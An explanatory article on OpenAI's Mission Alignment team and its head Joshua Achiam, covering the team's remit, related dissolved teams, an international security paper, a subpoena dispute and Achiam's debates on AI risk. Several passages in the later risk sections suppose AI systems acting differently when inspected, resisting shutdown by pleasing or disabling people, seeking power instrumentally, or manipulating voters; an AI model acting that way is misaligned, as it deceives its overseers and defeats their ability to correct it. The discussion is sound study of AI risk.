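# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and its head, Joshua Achiam, 2024 to 2026

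## What was the Mission Alignment team, and why did OpenAI create it?

The Mission Alignment team was a group of about seven people at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It worked on what OpenAI's stated mission means and how to explain it to employees and the public. It did no technical research on making AI models safe, although its name led some people to think it did. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist who had been at OpenAI since 2017, led the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Achiam's appointment on September 25, 2024. OpenAI had broken up the team by February 2026, when Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

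### The mission, AGI and two kinds of alignment

In its public policy agenda, OpenAI gives its mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term used loosely in the field. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article from October 2024. This definition is based on economic performance, so a machine could meet it without resembling a human mind. It could also meet it while leaving most people worse off, so building AGI would not by itself fulfil the mission. OpenAI would also have to ensure that everyone benefits, and the definition doesn't help in judging when it has done so. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the same outcome,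 so in principle it could succeed without building AGI itself.

Even the first half is less precise than it looks. In an October 2024 post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that suggests a single threshold when there is really a range. Brundage was then OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, and his team had been developing a scale of levels to use instead.

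Alignment research usually means technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A former member of OpenAI's alignment team, who posts on the forum LessWrong as William S, has described what this work involved between 2021 and 2024. He first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model whose output is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. His group developed critiques, a technique in which one language model looks for mistakes in what another has written. He then refined a method for using a language model to explain the "features" inside a language model, which are internal patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. Later he managed four people who were trying to understand such features in context. All of this work studies models, and a researcher can test whether a technique works, for instance by counting the mistakes that a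 critique catches.

Mission alignment instead concerns the company and the effects of its technology. Suppose a model follows every instruction faithfully and harms none of its users, but its owner sets a price that only rich firms can afford. An alignment researcher would find no fault in the model, but someone asking about OpenAI's mission would have many objections that no experiment on the model would settle.

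Mission alignment is easy to confuse with AI alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opened *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* by apologising for having called Achiam OpenAI's head of alignment the week before. He wrote that both roles matter but are very different. When the team ended, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) still described the team's purpose as if it had been responsible for the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

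### The announcement and the remit

On September 25, 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving after six and a half years. That afternoon, Altman posted on X a note to staff saying that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were leaving too. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted him as writing that the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". He also announced new appointments, including Mark Chen as senior vice president of research, with Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist.

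In the same run of appointments, Altman named Achiam head of mission alignment, a new role. Altman wrote in his note to staff, covered in Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*, that Achiam would work across the company to see that OpenAI got all its pieces right, including its culture, so that it would be in a position to succeed at the mission. He described the role in one sentence and did not list any team members or any decisions that would be Achiam's to make.

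Later descriptions of the job differ somewhat. Achiam's biography on OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of a public talk he gave that February, still lists him as head of mission alignment, "supporting the organization in defining and evangelizing the mission". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, described the team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, quoted OpenAI calling the team "a support function".

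Altman's sentence describes an internal job. Someone responsible for making sure that a company's parts and culture are right will presumably find some of them wrong and say so. Promoting and evangelizing are aimed at an outside audience that needs persuading. "Defining" falls between the two and is potentially the most important word in any of these descriptions, since whoever defines a mission also decides what would count as betraying it. But the biography says Achiam *supports* the organization in defining the mission, which leaves the decision with others. Altman also had every reason to make the role sound important, since he was writing on the day he created it. OpenAI had as good a reason to make the team sound minor when it used the phrase "support function", because it was explaining why it no longer needed the team.

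None of these accounts gives the team authority over products, launches or research. Neither Altman nor the company wrote that Achiam could delay a release, that a research group had to answer to him, or that anyone had to consult him before a decision. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese-language article on Achiam's later departure, cites unnamed Silicon Valley analysts who call his chief futurist title a promotion in name and a demotion in fact. The article adds that he no longer had a veto over actual business, which implies that he once had one. But 徐 gives no example of a veto and names nobody who saw one, and such a power would be hard to reconcile with the description of the team as "a support function". The team probably had only the influence Achiam could win by argument.

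### Two teams that OpenAI dissolved in 2024

OpenAI created the new role after closing one older group that worked on similar concerns and before closing another. The first was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was meant to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, but according to reporting that Obsolete cites, the team never received it. Both leaders left in May 2024. As he left, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research.

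The second was the AGI Readiness team, a policy group under Brundage that was much closer to what Mission Alignment became. Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. Teams he had led also started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and drove its first several system cards, which set out a model's risks and test results. He resigned in late October 2024, four weeks after Altman's note, saying that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading AI company, nor the world was ready. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His stated reasons for leaving included the limits on what he could publish and a wish to be less biased. OpenAI disbanded the team as he left. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers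 departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the company moved the team's staff to other teams.

Some of its work went to Achiam. Brundage wrote that the economic research group would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, that the rest of the staff would join various teams, and that he was working closely with Achiam on the "transfer of some projects to the Mission Alignment team he is building". He did not name the projects in the post or in the message to colleagues that Obsolete reprinted. The levels-of-AI scale is an obvious candidate because it was unfinished work on what AGI means, but Brundage did not say where it was going. His wording shows that Achiam, whom Altman had already named as head, was still putting the team together a month after the announcement.

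The transfer was also incomplete. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on digital sentience, AI agent governance and tests for dangerous capabilities, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that with the AGI Readiness team gone, she could not see a place for herself to continue that kind of work. It is not known whether she had considered Mission Alignment, but she evidently did not see it as a replacement.

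### Why then?

Altman gave no reason for creating the role beyond wanting the company to succeed at its mission, but several things happening at the time might have prompted it. The day after his note, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that OpenAI was planning to free itself from its nonprofit parent's control while raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. The nonprofit's board, which existed to hold the business to the mission, had fired Altman for a few days in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had told Fortune that about half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. Jeffrey Wu, who also left that summer, said that the original nonprofit had "had its mission reinterpreted to be fully aligned with profit".

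With employees saying such things, Altman may have put a respected safety researcher in charge of the mission to reassure the people who remained and to hear about problems early. That is a reasonable guess, and it fits his mention of culture, but it is based on the timing. No memo or testimony has come out that connects the role to the departures or to the restructuring, and Altman may have been planning it for months and put all his personnel news into one post.

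### Joshua Achiam before 2024

His choice of Achiam is easier to understand. Achiam took degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida. He told the OpenAI Forum in 2026 that he had hoped to work towards faster-than-light travel, but decided that artificial intelligence might help with such problems sooner than he could. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and stayed on as a research scientist working on safety.

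Learning by trial and error is dangerous when some errors cause damage, and two of Achiam's papers address this problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which he wrote with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel, separates what the system should seek from what it should avoid. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unsafe act, so the designer has to guess how large the penalty should be. Achiam and his co-authors instead totaled a cost separately from the reward and set a limit on it. Their algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most a limit d. It changes the policy in small steps, and they proved a bound on how far any one step could push the cost over the limit.

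*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Achiam wrote with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei, now the head of rival company Anthropic, provided a set of test tasks. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes in rooms full of hazards. The three researchers reported that Achiam's own 2017 algorithm was worse at staying within the limits than an older, simpler method, which adjusts the size of the penalty during training.

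More people know Achiam for Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free course that OpenAI released in 2018. It introduces the theory, provides short, readable versions of the main algorithms and offers advice for aspiring researchers. He says he moved away from technical work gradually, as he came to think that some safety questions depend on "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk".

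Achiam also had a reputation inside OpenAI for speaking up, which a lawsuit made public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and dropped their safety commitments in pursuit of profit. Achiam testified before a federal jury in Oakland on May 13, 2026. He described an all-hands meeting in February 2018, attended by 50 to 60 employees (The American Bazaar, 2026), at which Musk, who was leaving, talked about racing ahead of Google. Achiam, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year, questioned whether that was compatible with safety. He testified that Musk called him a "jackass" (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

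Musk, however, testified that he might have said something friendly along the lines of "don't be a jackass", but denied calling anyone a jackass. "This was not friendly," Achiam told the court, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. Under cross-examination, Achiam faced questions about his financial stake in OpenAI, which Musk was suing. He held shares worth millions of dollars and had already sold more than $10 million worth. His account has some physical support, a small trophy from colleagues in the shape of half a donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the lawyers read the inscription aloud for the press. The trophy doesn't establish Musk's exact words or tone, but it makes it hard to believe that Achiam invented the story for the trial.

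## What work can be traced to the team?

The fullest account of the team's work is one sentence from Achiam. In a February 2026 talk that OpenAI (2026) posted online, he said that as head of mission alignment he had "focused a lot on" three subjects: how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could better use AI to help people, and what new kinds of risk "might go beyond present-day safety frameworks". He added that he had spent a lot of time talking to people outside the AI industry about their lives and worries.

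Only the work on international security has a matching publication, a paper from the same month. No guide or programme for philanthropies, or list of new risks, has surfaced. The paper discusses some dangers that safety frameworks tend to leave out, such as AI working out state secrets from public information, so Achiam may have had those in mind. He also spoke at The Curve conference in 2025. The rest of the work may have gone into internal memos and conversations, which would suit a team that had to explain the mission to staff, but in that case nobody outside OpenAI can judge it.

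The work can't be traced through the team's other members either. The coverage doesn't name them, and Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI did not disclose where they went.

### The paper on international security

*AI and International Security* (2026), by Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Achiam, tries to identify what governments most need to know about AI but cannot yet find out. The four interviewed 18 people, including former navy secretary Richard Danzig, former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. All 18 had worked for American institutions, which is a narrow base for a paper about relations between nations, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper does not list the questions or tally the answers, so the interviews are useful mainly as expert opinion.

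Several of the experts worried less about AI itself than about whether institutions could absorb it. Danzig compared an unprepared military to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict what would happen.

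Pruet and colleagues describe three "pathways" by which AI could change relations between nations, and list technical questions under each.

| Pathway | Technical uncertainties |
|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When and how AI will speed up militarily important science; how far it will lower the cost of cyber, chemical, biological and other attacks; what would let it outdo people at strategy and negotiation |
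| Resources for national power | Whether computing will become a decisive resource; how far the computing available for running models will shape growth and military advantage; how much computing and research it takes to reach key capabilities; how costs will change |
| Understanding of the strategic environment | Whether AI can infer protected information from unprotected information; how well it can turn mixed and deceptive data into useful options; how far it will shorten decisions; whether major discoveries could happen unseen in a datacentre; how well it can predict and shape behaviour |

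They then examine one question from each pathway at length. For deterrence, they ask whether AI will speed up the underlying science. Their main example is submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them and so cannot destroy them all in a first strike. The United States plans to build twelve of the new Columbia class and keep them in service for decades.

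If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make 100 years of progress by 2040 and reach the level that planners expected in 2130. The paper puts this fifty years beyond the state of science at the end of the last submarine's planned life, which implies that the submarine would retire in about 2080 and would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040.

The timing depends heavily on the factor of ten. At ten times the usual speed, sensing would reach its expected 2080 level in 2035. At five times it would get there in 2040, and at twice not until 2055, when the last submarine would already have been in service for years. Pruet and his co-authors offer the tenfold figure as an illustration. It happens to match a goal they quote from Microsoft's chief executive, to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with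 a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down, because researchers could keep a wrong theory for longer if AI helped them make good predictions with it. Pruet and his co-authors think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but in February 2026 they could find "very few measurements" of acceleration.

They do describe how it might happen. A metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Superconducting sensors can detect such disturbances, but they need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. If AI helped find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, navies could deploy these sensors more easily. When the four wrote, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

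Even then, a navy would have to build the sensors, test them and spread them across an ocean. The example assumes that this work could keep pace with the science, although Danzig had told the authors that the military impact of AI depended mostly on assimilation. It also assumes that detection improves faster than concealment, yet the paper's list of possible breakthroughs includes coatings that would make ships and aircraft harder to detect. Faster science might still weaken deterrence, since neither side could be sure which was ahead, but that is a weaker conclusion than the claim that a fleet would be obsolete before it was complete.

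On the strategic environment, they ask whether AI will shorten how long a government can keep a secret. They distinguish "social secrets", such as what ministers said about a war plan, from "technological secrets", which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. An AI system might reconstruct a meeting from what it could learn about the participants, without a spy or a leak. It might also discover a technological secret independently, as outside researchers did with public key cryptography, an encryption method that British intelligence had found years earlier and kept secret. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years and some indefinitely, so even a gradual improvement in inference could matter. The argument depends on secrets leaving enough traces for a system to work from and on governments acting on the result. A government might hesitate to risk much on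 a reconstruction it could not check.

### Could computing power become national power?

The remaining question, about resources, concerns inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a trained model, including letting it work longer on a problem before it answers. With more of it, a model can produce better answers as well as more answers. In his February talk, Achiam compared this to chess. A chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, then chooses the move that leads to the best outcome. He said that a program looking ten moves ahead would "probably always win" against one looking five ahead.

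He then applied this to nations. If two nations are in a contest and one has far more computing power for planning, it will probably find the better strategy. Each therefore has a reason to match or exceed the other's computing power, but one that gets far ahead may look threatening. Achiam compared the problem to nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s and called for research on how to stop a crisis from escalating.

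The comparison leaves out how quickly the computation grows as a program looks further ahead. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Counting both players' moves, a program that checks everything five moves ahead must examine about 30^5, or 24 million, lines of play. At ten moves it must examine 30^10, or about 590 trillion, which is 24 million times as many. Good programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice, but with the standard method, looking ten moves ahead still takes more than a thousand times as much work as looking five ahead. Pruet and his co-authors ask what a nation could do with ten times its adversary's computing power. With that advantage, a chess program that checks every line could look less than one extra move ahead.

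Language models don't search this way, so the numbers don't apply to them, but the argument still depends on extra computing producing a worthwhile amount of foresight. Achiam acknowledged that models would need more research before they could turn very long thinking into better results. Chess players also see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning, while governments have to guess at much of this. Planning further ahead from a wrong guess may only make them more confident in it.

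Pruet and colleagues offer a partial answer, that a small advantage can matter if it crosses a threshold. They describe a "trap" as a move that looks attractive until one plans far enough ahead to see the harm. If the harm appears at the seventh step, a side that can plan seven steps ahead will avoid a trap that catches a side that can plan only six. They mention military logistics as an example, but do not estimate how far ahead one must plan to see real traps, so it is hard to tell how often a modest lead in computing would be decisive.

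They also consider when such a lead might cause a war. The nation that is behind in AI can either attack its rival's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, waiting does little harm and an attack would do more harm than it prevented. If a little more computing brings a sudden and decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than attacking, assuming that an attack could set the leader back and that the weaker nation has no hope of catching up. The weaker nation's beliefs about the future of AI may matter as much as the truth, so the authors want AI companies to help settle the question.

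To track the balance, they propose measuring how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain, which they call National Inference Compute. They would also measure how long a government would need to redirect computing power in an emergency, since a large supply might be of little help if it is scattered.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because its business depends on a lot of computing power. In its summary of Achiam's talk, the company wrote of "investing in compute capacity as a foundation of national power". Achiam was more careful and said the area needed "systematic and rigorous study". He and his co-authors also warned that a nation could weaken itself by investing too heavily in the wrong kind of AI.

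### Who should get credit for the paper?

The paper is dated February 6, 2026, days before OpenAI announced Achiam's new title, and does not mention the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI may already have disbanded the team by then, since Platformer reported that it had done so "in recent weeks". In the newsletter that carried *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam's announcement of the job, OpenAI presented the paper as work he had done "in his new role". Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, called it "Josh's paper" there, although Achiam is listed last of the four authors and Pruet first. Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the national laboratories and the intelligence community, was joining Achiam in the new office. There is no evidence that he had belonged to the old team.

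On the other hand, 18 interviews take more than a few days to arrange and write up. One of the paper's references was consulted on January 22, and Achiam named international security first among the subjects he had worked on as head. He probably did much of his share of the paper while he still led the team, and OpenAI published it just as his title changed. That would make it partly the work of the team's head, but it is unknown whether any other member contributed.

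### The subpoena dispute

Achiam's most visible act as head of mission alignment was to criticise OpenAI. In early August 2025, the company served separate subpoenas on Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that would protect whistleblowers and require large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

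Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill before describing the episode on X on October 10. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, an accusation Goldman (2025) covered in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. He added that Musk did not fund Encode and had no part in SB 53.

OpenAI had a reason to ask Calvin and Encode about Musk, but it asked for much more. In counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) had accused him of a "relentless" campaign against it, including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made the nine requests public, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Several were about Musk and his associates. Others sought all of Encode's funding sources and every document about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI,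 whether or not they involved Musk.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, argued that the counterclaims justified only narrow requests about Musk's alleged harassment. He pointed out that three other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in the case, but all had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans. Page had worked with several of the recipients, so he was not a neutral observer. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

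Achiam responded to Calvin on X the same day. He wrote, at "possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn't seem great". He did not give his opinion of SB 53, but he said that whistleblower protections were important and praised Calvin for speaking up. He wrote that OpenAI had every right to take part in debates about regulation and that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but that the company could fight him using information that was already public.

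His main concern was that OpenAI could lose all the trust it had earned if it even *seemed* to target "the little guy". He drew this lesson from what he considered the company's worst crisis, over agreements that used threats to departing employees' equity to stop them from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo had exposed the practice, and Achiam called him "genuinely heroic" for it. Achiam believed that dangerous uses of power grow out of "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and he offered his posts as pushback. He did not call the subpoenas illegal or blame any colleague, and he described OpenAI's staff as people who want to do the right thing.

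Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine part of litigation and wrote that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered comments to harmonise the bill with other standards. Those comments included a letter asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. When critics pointed to the request for all documents on SB 53, Kwon replied that such wording was standard and that lawyers on each side would negotiate to narrow it.

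The wording of the requests supports Calvin's complaint about their scope, but doesn't show why OpenAI made them. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also thought OpenAI might plausibly have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that was any better.

There is no record of OpenAI changing its conduct. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Kwon wrote that "discovery is now closed", so by October there was little left to withdraw, but OpenAI could still have apologised or promised narrower requests in future. Achiam reminded his colleagues that the company had corrected itself after Kokotajlo's disclosures, but this time a senior executive publicly defended its conduct.

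Achiam evidently had some freedom to dissent. Kwon said in his reply to Calvin that staff could express their own views on regulation, and Achiam kept his post until the team ended some months later. But criticising the company's legal tactics is riskier than disagreeing about a bill, and Achiam clearly did not assume he was safe. Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, agreed that Achiam was taking a risk, but thought it reasonable for any company to discourage employees from discussing its failings in public.

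There is less evidence that the team had influence. Achiam wrote that he had lately been describing his role as "something like a 'public advocate'" and gave this as his reason for speaking, but said the views were all his own. He objected two months after OpenAI had served the subpoenas. He may not have known about them, in which case OpenAI left its head of mission alignment out of a decision he thought could damage the mission, or he may have argued against them internally without success. In May 2026 he testified for OpenAI in the lawsuit that had led to the subpoenas.

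## What did Achiam argue about AI risk and society?

Achiam has long argued that AI could end humanity, but that the people most worried about this greatly overestimate the near-term danger. He made much of the case on X before he ran the Mission Alignment team. Mowshowitz collected the posts in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* in October 2024, partly to make amends for two mistakes. He had gotten Achiam's job wrong, and he had read one post as a lecture telling effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, that misaligned AGI posed no real danger. After reading more, he concluded that Achiam clearly thought it did. Achiam looked over a draft for major errors, so the article is a good guide to what he had written, though he did not necessarily agree with Mowshowitz's replies.

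Both men write about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Achiam called it "real, even if unlikely" in April 2023. A year later he wrote that "total doomerism is baseless", but called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible".

### Would ordinary safety practices be enough?

In March 2021, Achiam wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other kinds of engineering. That meant looking for hazards, deciding which mattered most and explaining their reasoning so that others could follow it. He thought rejecting these practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made.

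Mowshowitz agreed that AI companies needed such practices and wrote that some major companies fell well short of them. But he did not expect the practices to be enough, unless following them made a company realize it had to stop, because the threats from AI are broader and very different. A capable AI system might behave better because an inspector is watching, unlike an aircraft part. Engineers also learn from unforeseen accidents, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. Achiam's claim is most convincing for failures that would happen first on a small scale.

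In April 2023 he explained what this work might involve. He expected companies to hand AI more and more decisions because the market would reward them for doing so. Many safety researchers, he wrote, assumed that AI would take power by stealth or force, when "it won't have to take what it is given freely". He therefore wanted researchers to study the decisions AI would be given. They might ask how to stop an AI from making financial choices that could wipe people out, or how to limit what it spends on its own retraining. In each field they would build datasets and safety constraints, then train the model to respect those constraints.

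Mowshowitz accepted that people would hand over power, but doubted this remedy suited the market Achiam had described. Customers want general agents that can take a vague request and advance their interests, a job that is hard to reduce to a list of well-defined decisions.

Achiam and Mowshowitz drew opposite conclusions from one case. Joshua Browder, an entrepreneur, announced that he had given an AI agent access to his bank, credit report and email, and was $217.85 better off. Achiam took such enthusiasm as a reason to think that AI would not fight people for resources, since "there just isn't a competition". Mowshowitz replied that the competition would begin this way, with everyone sending out an agent to win resources and anyone who refused falling behind. Achiam's point counters the fear that AI will take people's resources against their will, but it leaves open what agents will do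 once people have chosen to put them in charge.

### What does "one in a million" cover?

In November 2022, Achiam put the probability of "everyone dead in 10 years" at one in a million. He said only that the probability over the next 100 years was "much less than 100%".

The first figure covers only the outcome in which no human is alive in late 2032. It leaves out a disaster that kills billions but spares some people, and a world in which AI has permanently taken control but kept people alive. As Mowshowitz pointed out, it also leaves out the possibility that by 2032 humanity will be on a course to extinction that nobody can change. Achiam listed two further dangers. People might gradually change into something that some would call a loss of humanity, or they might ask a helpful, well-aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem and use the answer to build a superweapon. Mowshowitz said he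 would happily accept the superweapon risk if everything else were under control, and he mostly counted gradual change as a success. So part of their disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe.

Even for this narrow outcome, Mowshowitz did not see how Achiam could be so sure of his reasoning. If Achiam allowed a one in a thousand chance that his whole picture of AI was wrong, and a one in a hundred chance of extinction by 2032 in that case, the risk would be at least one in 100,000, ten times his estimate.

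Achiam had several reasons for expecting people to survive. He thought that physical limits largely ruled out a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself until nobody can stop it. He also argued in a November 2022 thread that an AGI that wanted to avoid being switched off could make people so happy that they wanted to keep it. He found this far more plausible than murder. But keeping billions of people happy forever might take an AGI more effort than disabling them once, and his argument includes no reason to expect that disabling them would fail.

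He gave a more general reason in *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, an undated essay on his website. On one view, AGI is like chaos theory, where a small change now could decide the whole future. On the other, it is like statistical mechanics, where the jolts of huge numbers of individual particles average out. Many AI systems would develop gradually, and no single event would matter much. Achiam placed himself at about 10 percent the first view and 90 percent the second. If he meant these as probabilities, his one-in-a-million estimate of extinction by 2032 implies a chance of at most one in 100,000 even if the chaotic view is right. But he may only have meant that he leaned heavily toward the second view.

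The comparison with particles works only if the systems fail more or less independently. Thousands of copies of one model could all make the same mistake, and Achiam listed "correlated risk" among his real worries in his 2022 thread. Extinction also can't average out, because nobody would be left to recover.

Krueger (2022), an AI safety researcher, replied that the thread made many good points that others in the field had underappreciated, but that he disagreed with it in several significant ways. Achiam wrote that anyone who put the chance that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" at 5 to 10 percent or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly". He also accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of calling for violence. Yudkowsky had proposed enforcing limits on AI with airstrikes on datacentres if necessary. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that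 governments ultimately back all laws with force, and that proposing a treaty is not an invitation to individuals to attack anyone.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. That is more than 100,000 times Achiam's figure, although Hubinger's estimate covers a period that ends four years later than Achiam's.

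The numbers reflect a disagreement between Achiam and Mowshowitz about what to assume when nobody can describe the future in detail. Achiam wanted people to discuss "likelihoods of scenarios" instead of arguing about whether doom was certain. Mowshowitz thought that in practice this method treats every future nobody has described as safe. He believed good outcomes were possible but people would have to engineer them. If he is right, finding a flaw in one disaster scenario should reassure people very little.

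### Does almost any goal lead an AI to seek power?

Many arguments for high risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead a capable AI to the same intermediate aims. Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips, more money and computing power would help, and so would avoiding shutdown. In its strong form, the idea is that almost any goal leads to these aims.

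Achiam challenged the strong form in March 2023. Any goal of the form "make X true" can be narrowed to "make X true by means of the actions Y", which leaves no room for seizing resources along the way. There are countless such narrow goals. If the goals that lead to power-seeking have "measure zero" among all goals, meaning that a randomly chosen goal has no chance of being one, then a slightly misaligned AI would almost surely be harmless. Achiam argued that nobody knew whether power-seeking goals were that rare, and that researchers had treated an open question as settled.

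Achiam framed the question as whether the space of goals is "dense" in harmless ones or in dangerous ones, but it could be dense in both. Between any two numbers there are both fractions and numbers that can't be written as fractions, yet a number picked at random from the number line has no chance of being a fraction. The risk depends on how likely training is to produce each kind of goal, and training doesn't pick goals at random.

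Mowshowitz accepted the logic for the narrow goals but found the conclusion absurd for any goals that people would plausibly give an AI. Most people spend most of their lives on things they want only for the sake of something else, such as earning money. He said that models already seemed to behave this way when it served their goals. A goal that lists every action leaves nothing to plan, and people want capable AI largely because they don't know which actions will work. Achiam was right to ask for evidence, but his argument gives little reason to expect that useful goals will be harmless.

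### Which values should AI protect?

In July 2023, Achiam complained that alignment researchers wanted AI to share human values but took little interest in the range of values people hold. He imagined one replying that the first task was to stop AI from killing literally everyone and that culture could wait, which he called the "ultimate cop out". He asked whether they were protecting the human body in its present form, people's current political beliefs, or the freedom to change both. If they meant that freedom, he asked how free the choice had to be. He also asked what kind of influence would be legitimate if they feared AI's influence on opinion.

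Mowshowitz thought Achiam had misunderstood them. Yudkowsky had written at length about human values sixteen years earlier, and had proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Its supporters favor it because they don't trust anyone, themselves included, to write down the right values now. Mowshowitz wanted to keep people alive and in control so that they could choose later. He also argued that developers can find out whether they are able to make an AI reflect chosen values without first knowing which values to choose.

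Mowshowitz has the better argument about extinction, since almost every set of values requires living people. His argument is weaker when AI changes what people want. If an AI persuaded voters to approve everything it proposed, they would still be alive and formally in control, and we would need the theory of legitimate influence that Achiam was asking for to explain what had gone wrong.

### A warning in December 2024

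Three months into the new job, Achiam mainly complained that people outside the field were not worried enough. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, and he responded with a thread about how little the world had prepared. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's o3 Sparks AGI Debate* reported that he found it "extremely strange" that more people did not believe in the changes likely to begin that decade. He expected AI to alter the prices of goods and labour first, and then to make companies rethink their strategies and people reconsider what work was for. He also expected upheaval in politics, health and personal relationships.

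"It will not be an easy century," Achiam wrote. "It will be a turbulent one." He thought success would bring unimaginable prosperity, but that failure was possible if people did not face the challenge. This was consistent with his low estimate of the risk of extinction, since he was describing a long series of disruptions, much as his essay had. But he had become more insistent that people should act early. The talk at The Curve in 2025 was about what he later called "the challenge of the Intelligence Age".

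### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

In his February 2026 talk for OpenAI, Achiam returned to the problem of values. He proposed that people tell one another which outcomes they feel good or bad about, and gradually turn the answers into specifications that everyone agrees on. Engineers would then build the technology to meet them. He had already complained in December 2022 that almost nobody in alignment thought it important to "actually write a damn specification", and a year later he was pleased to see that some people did.

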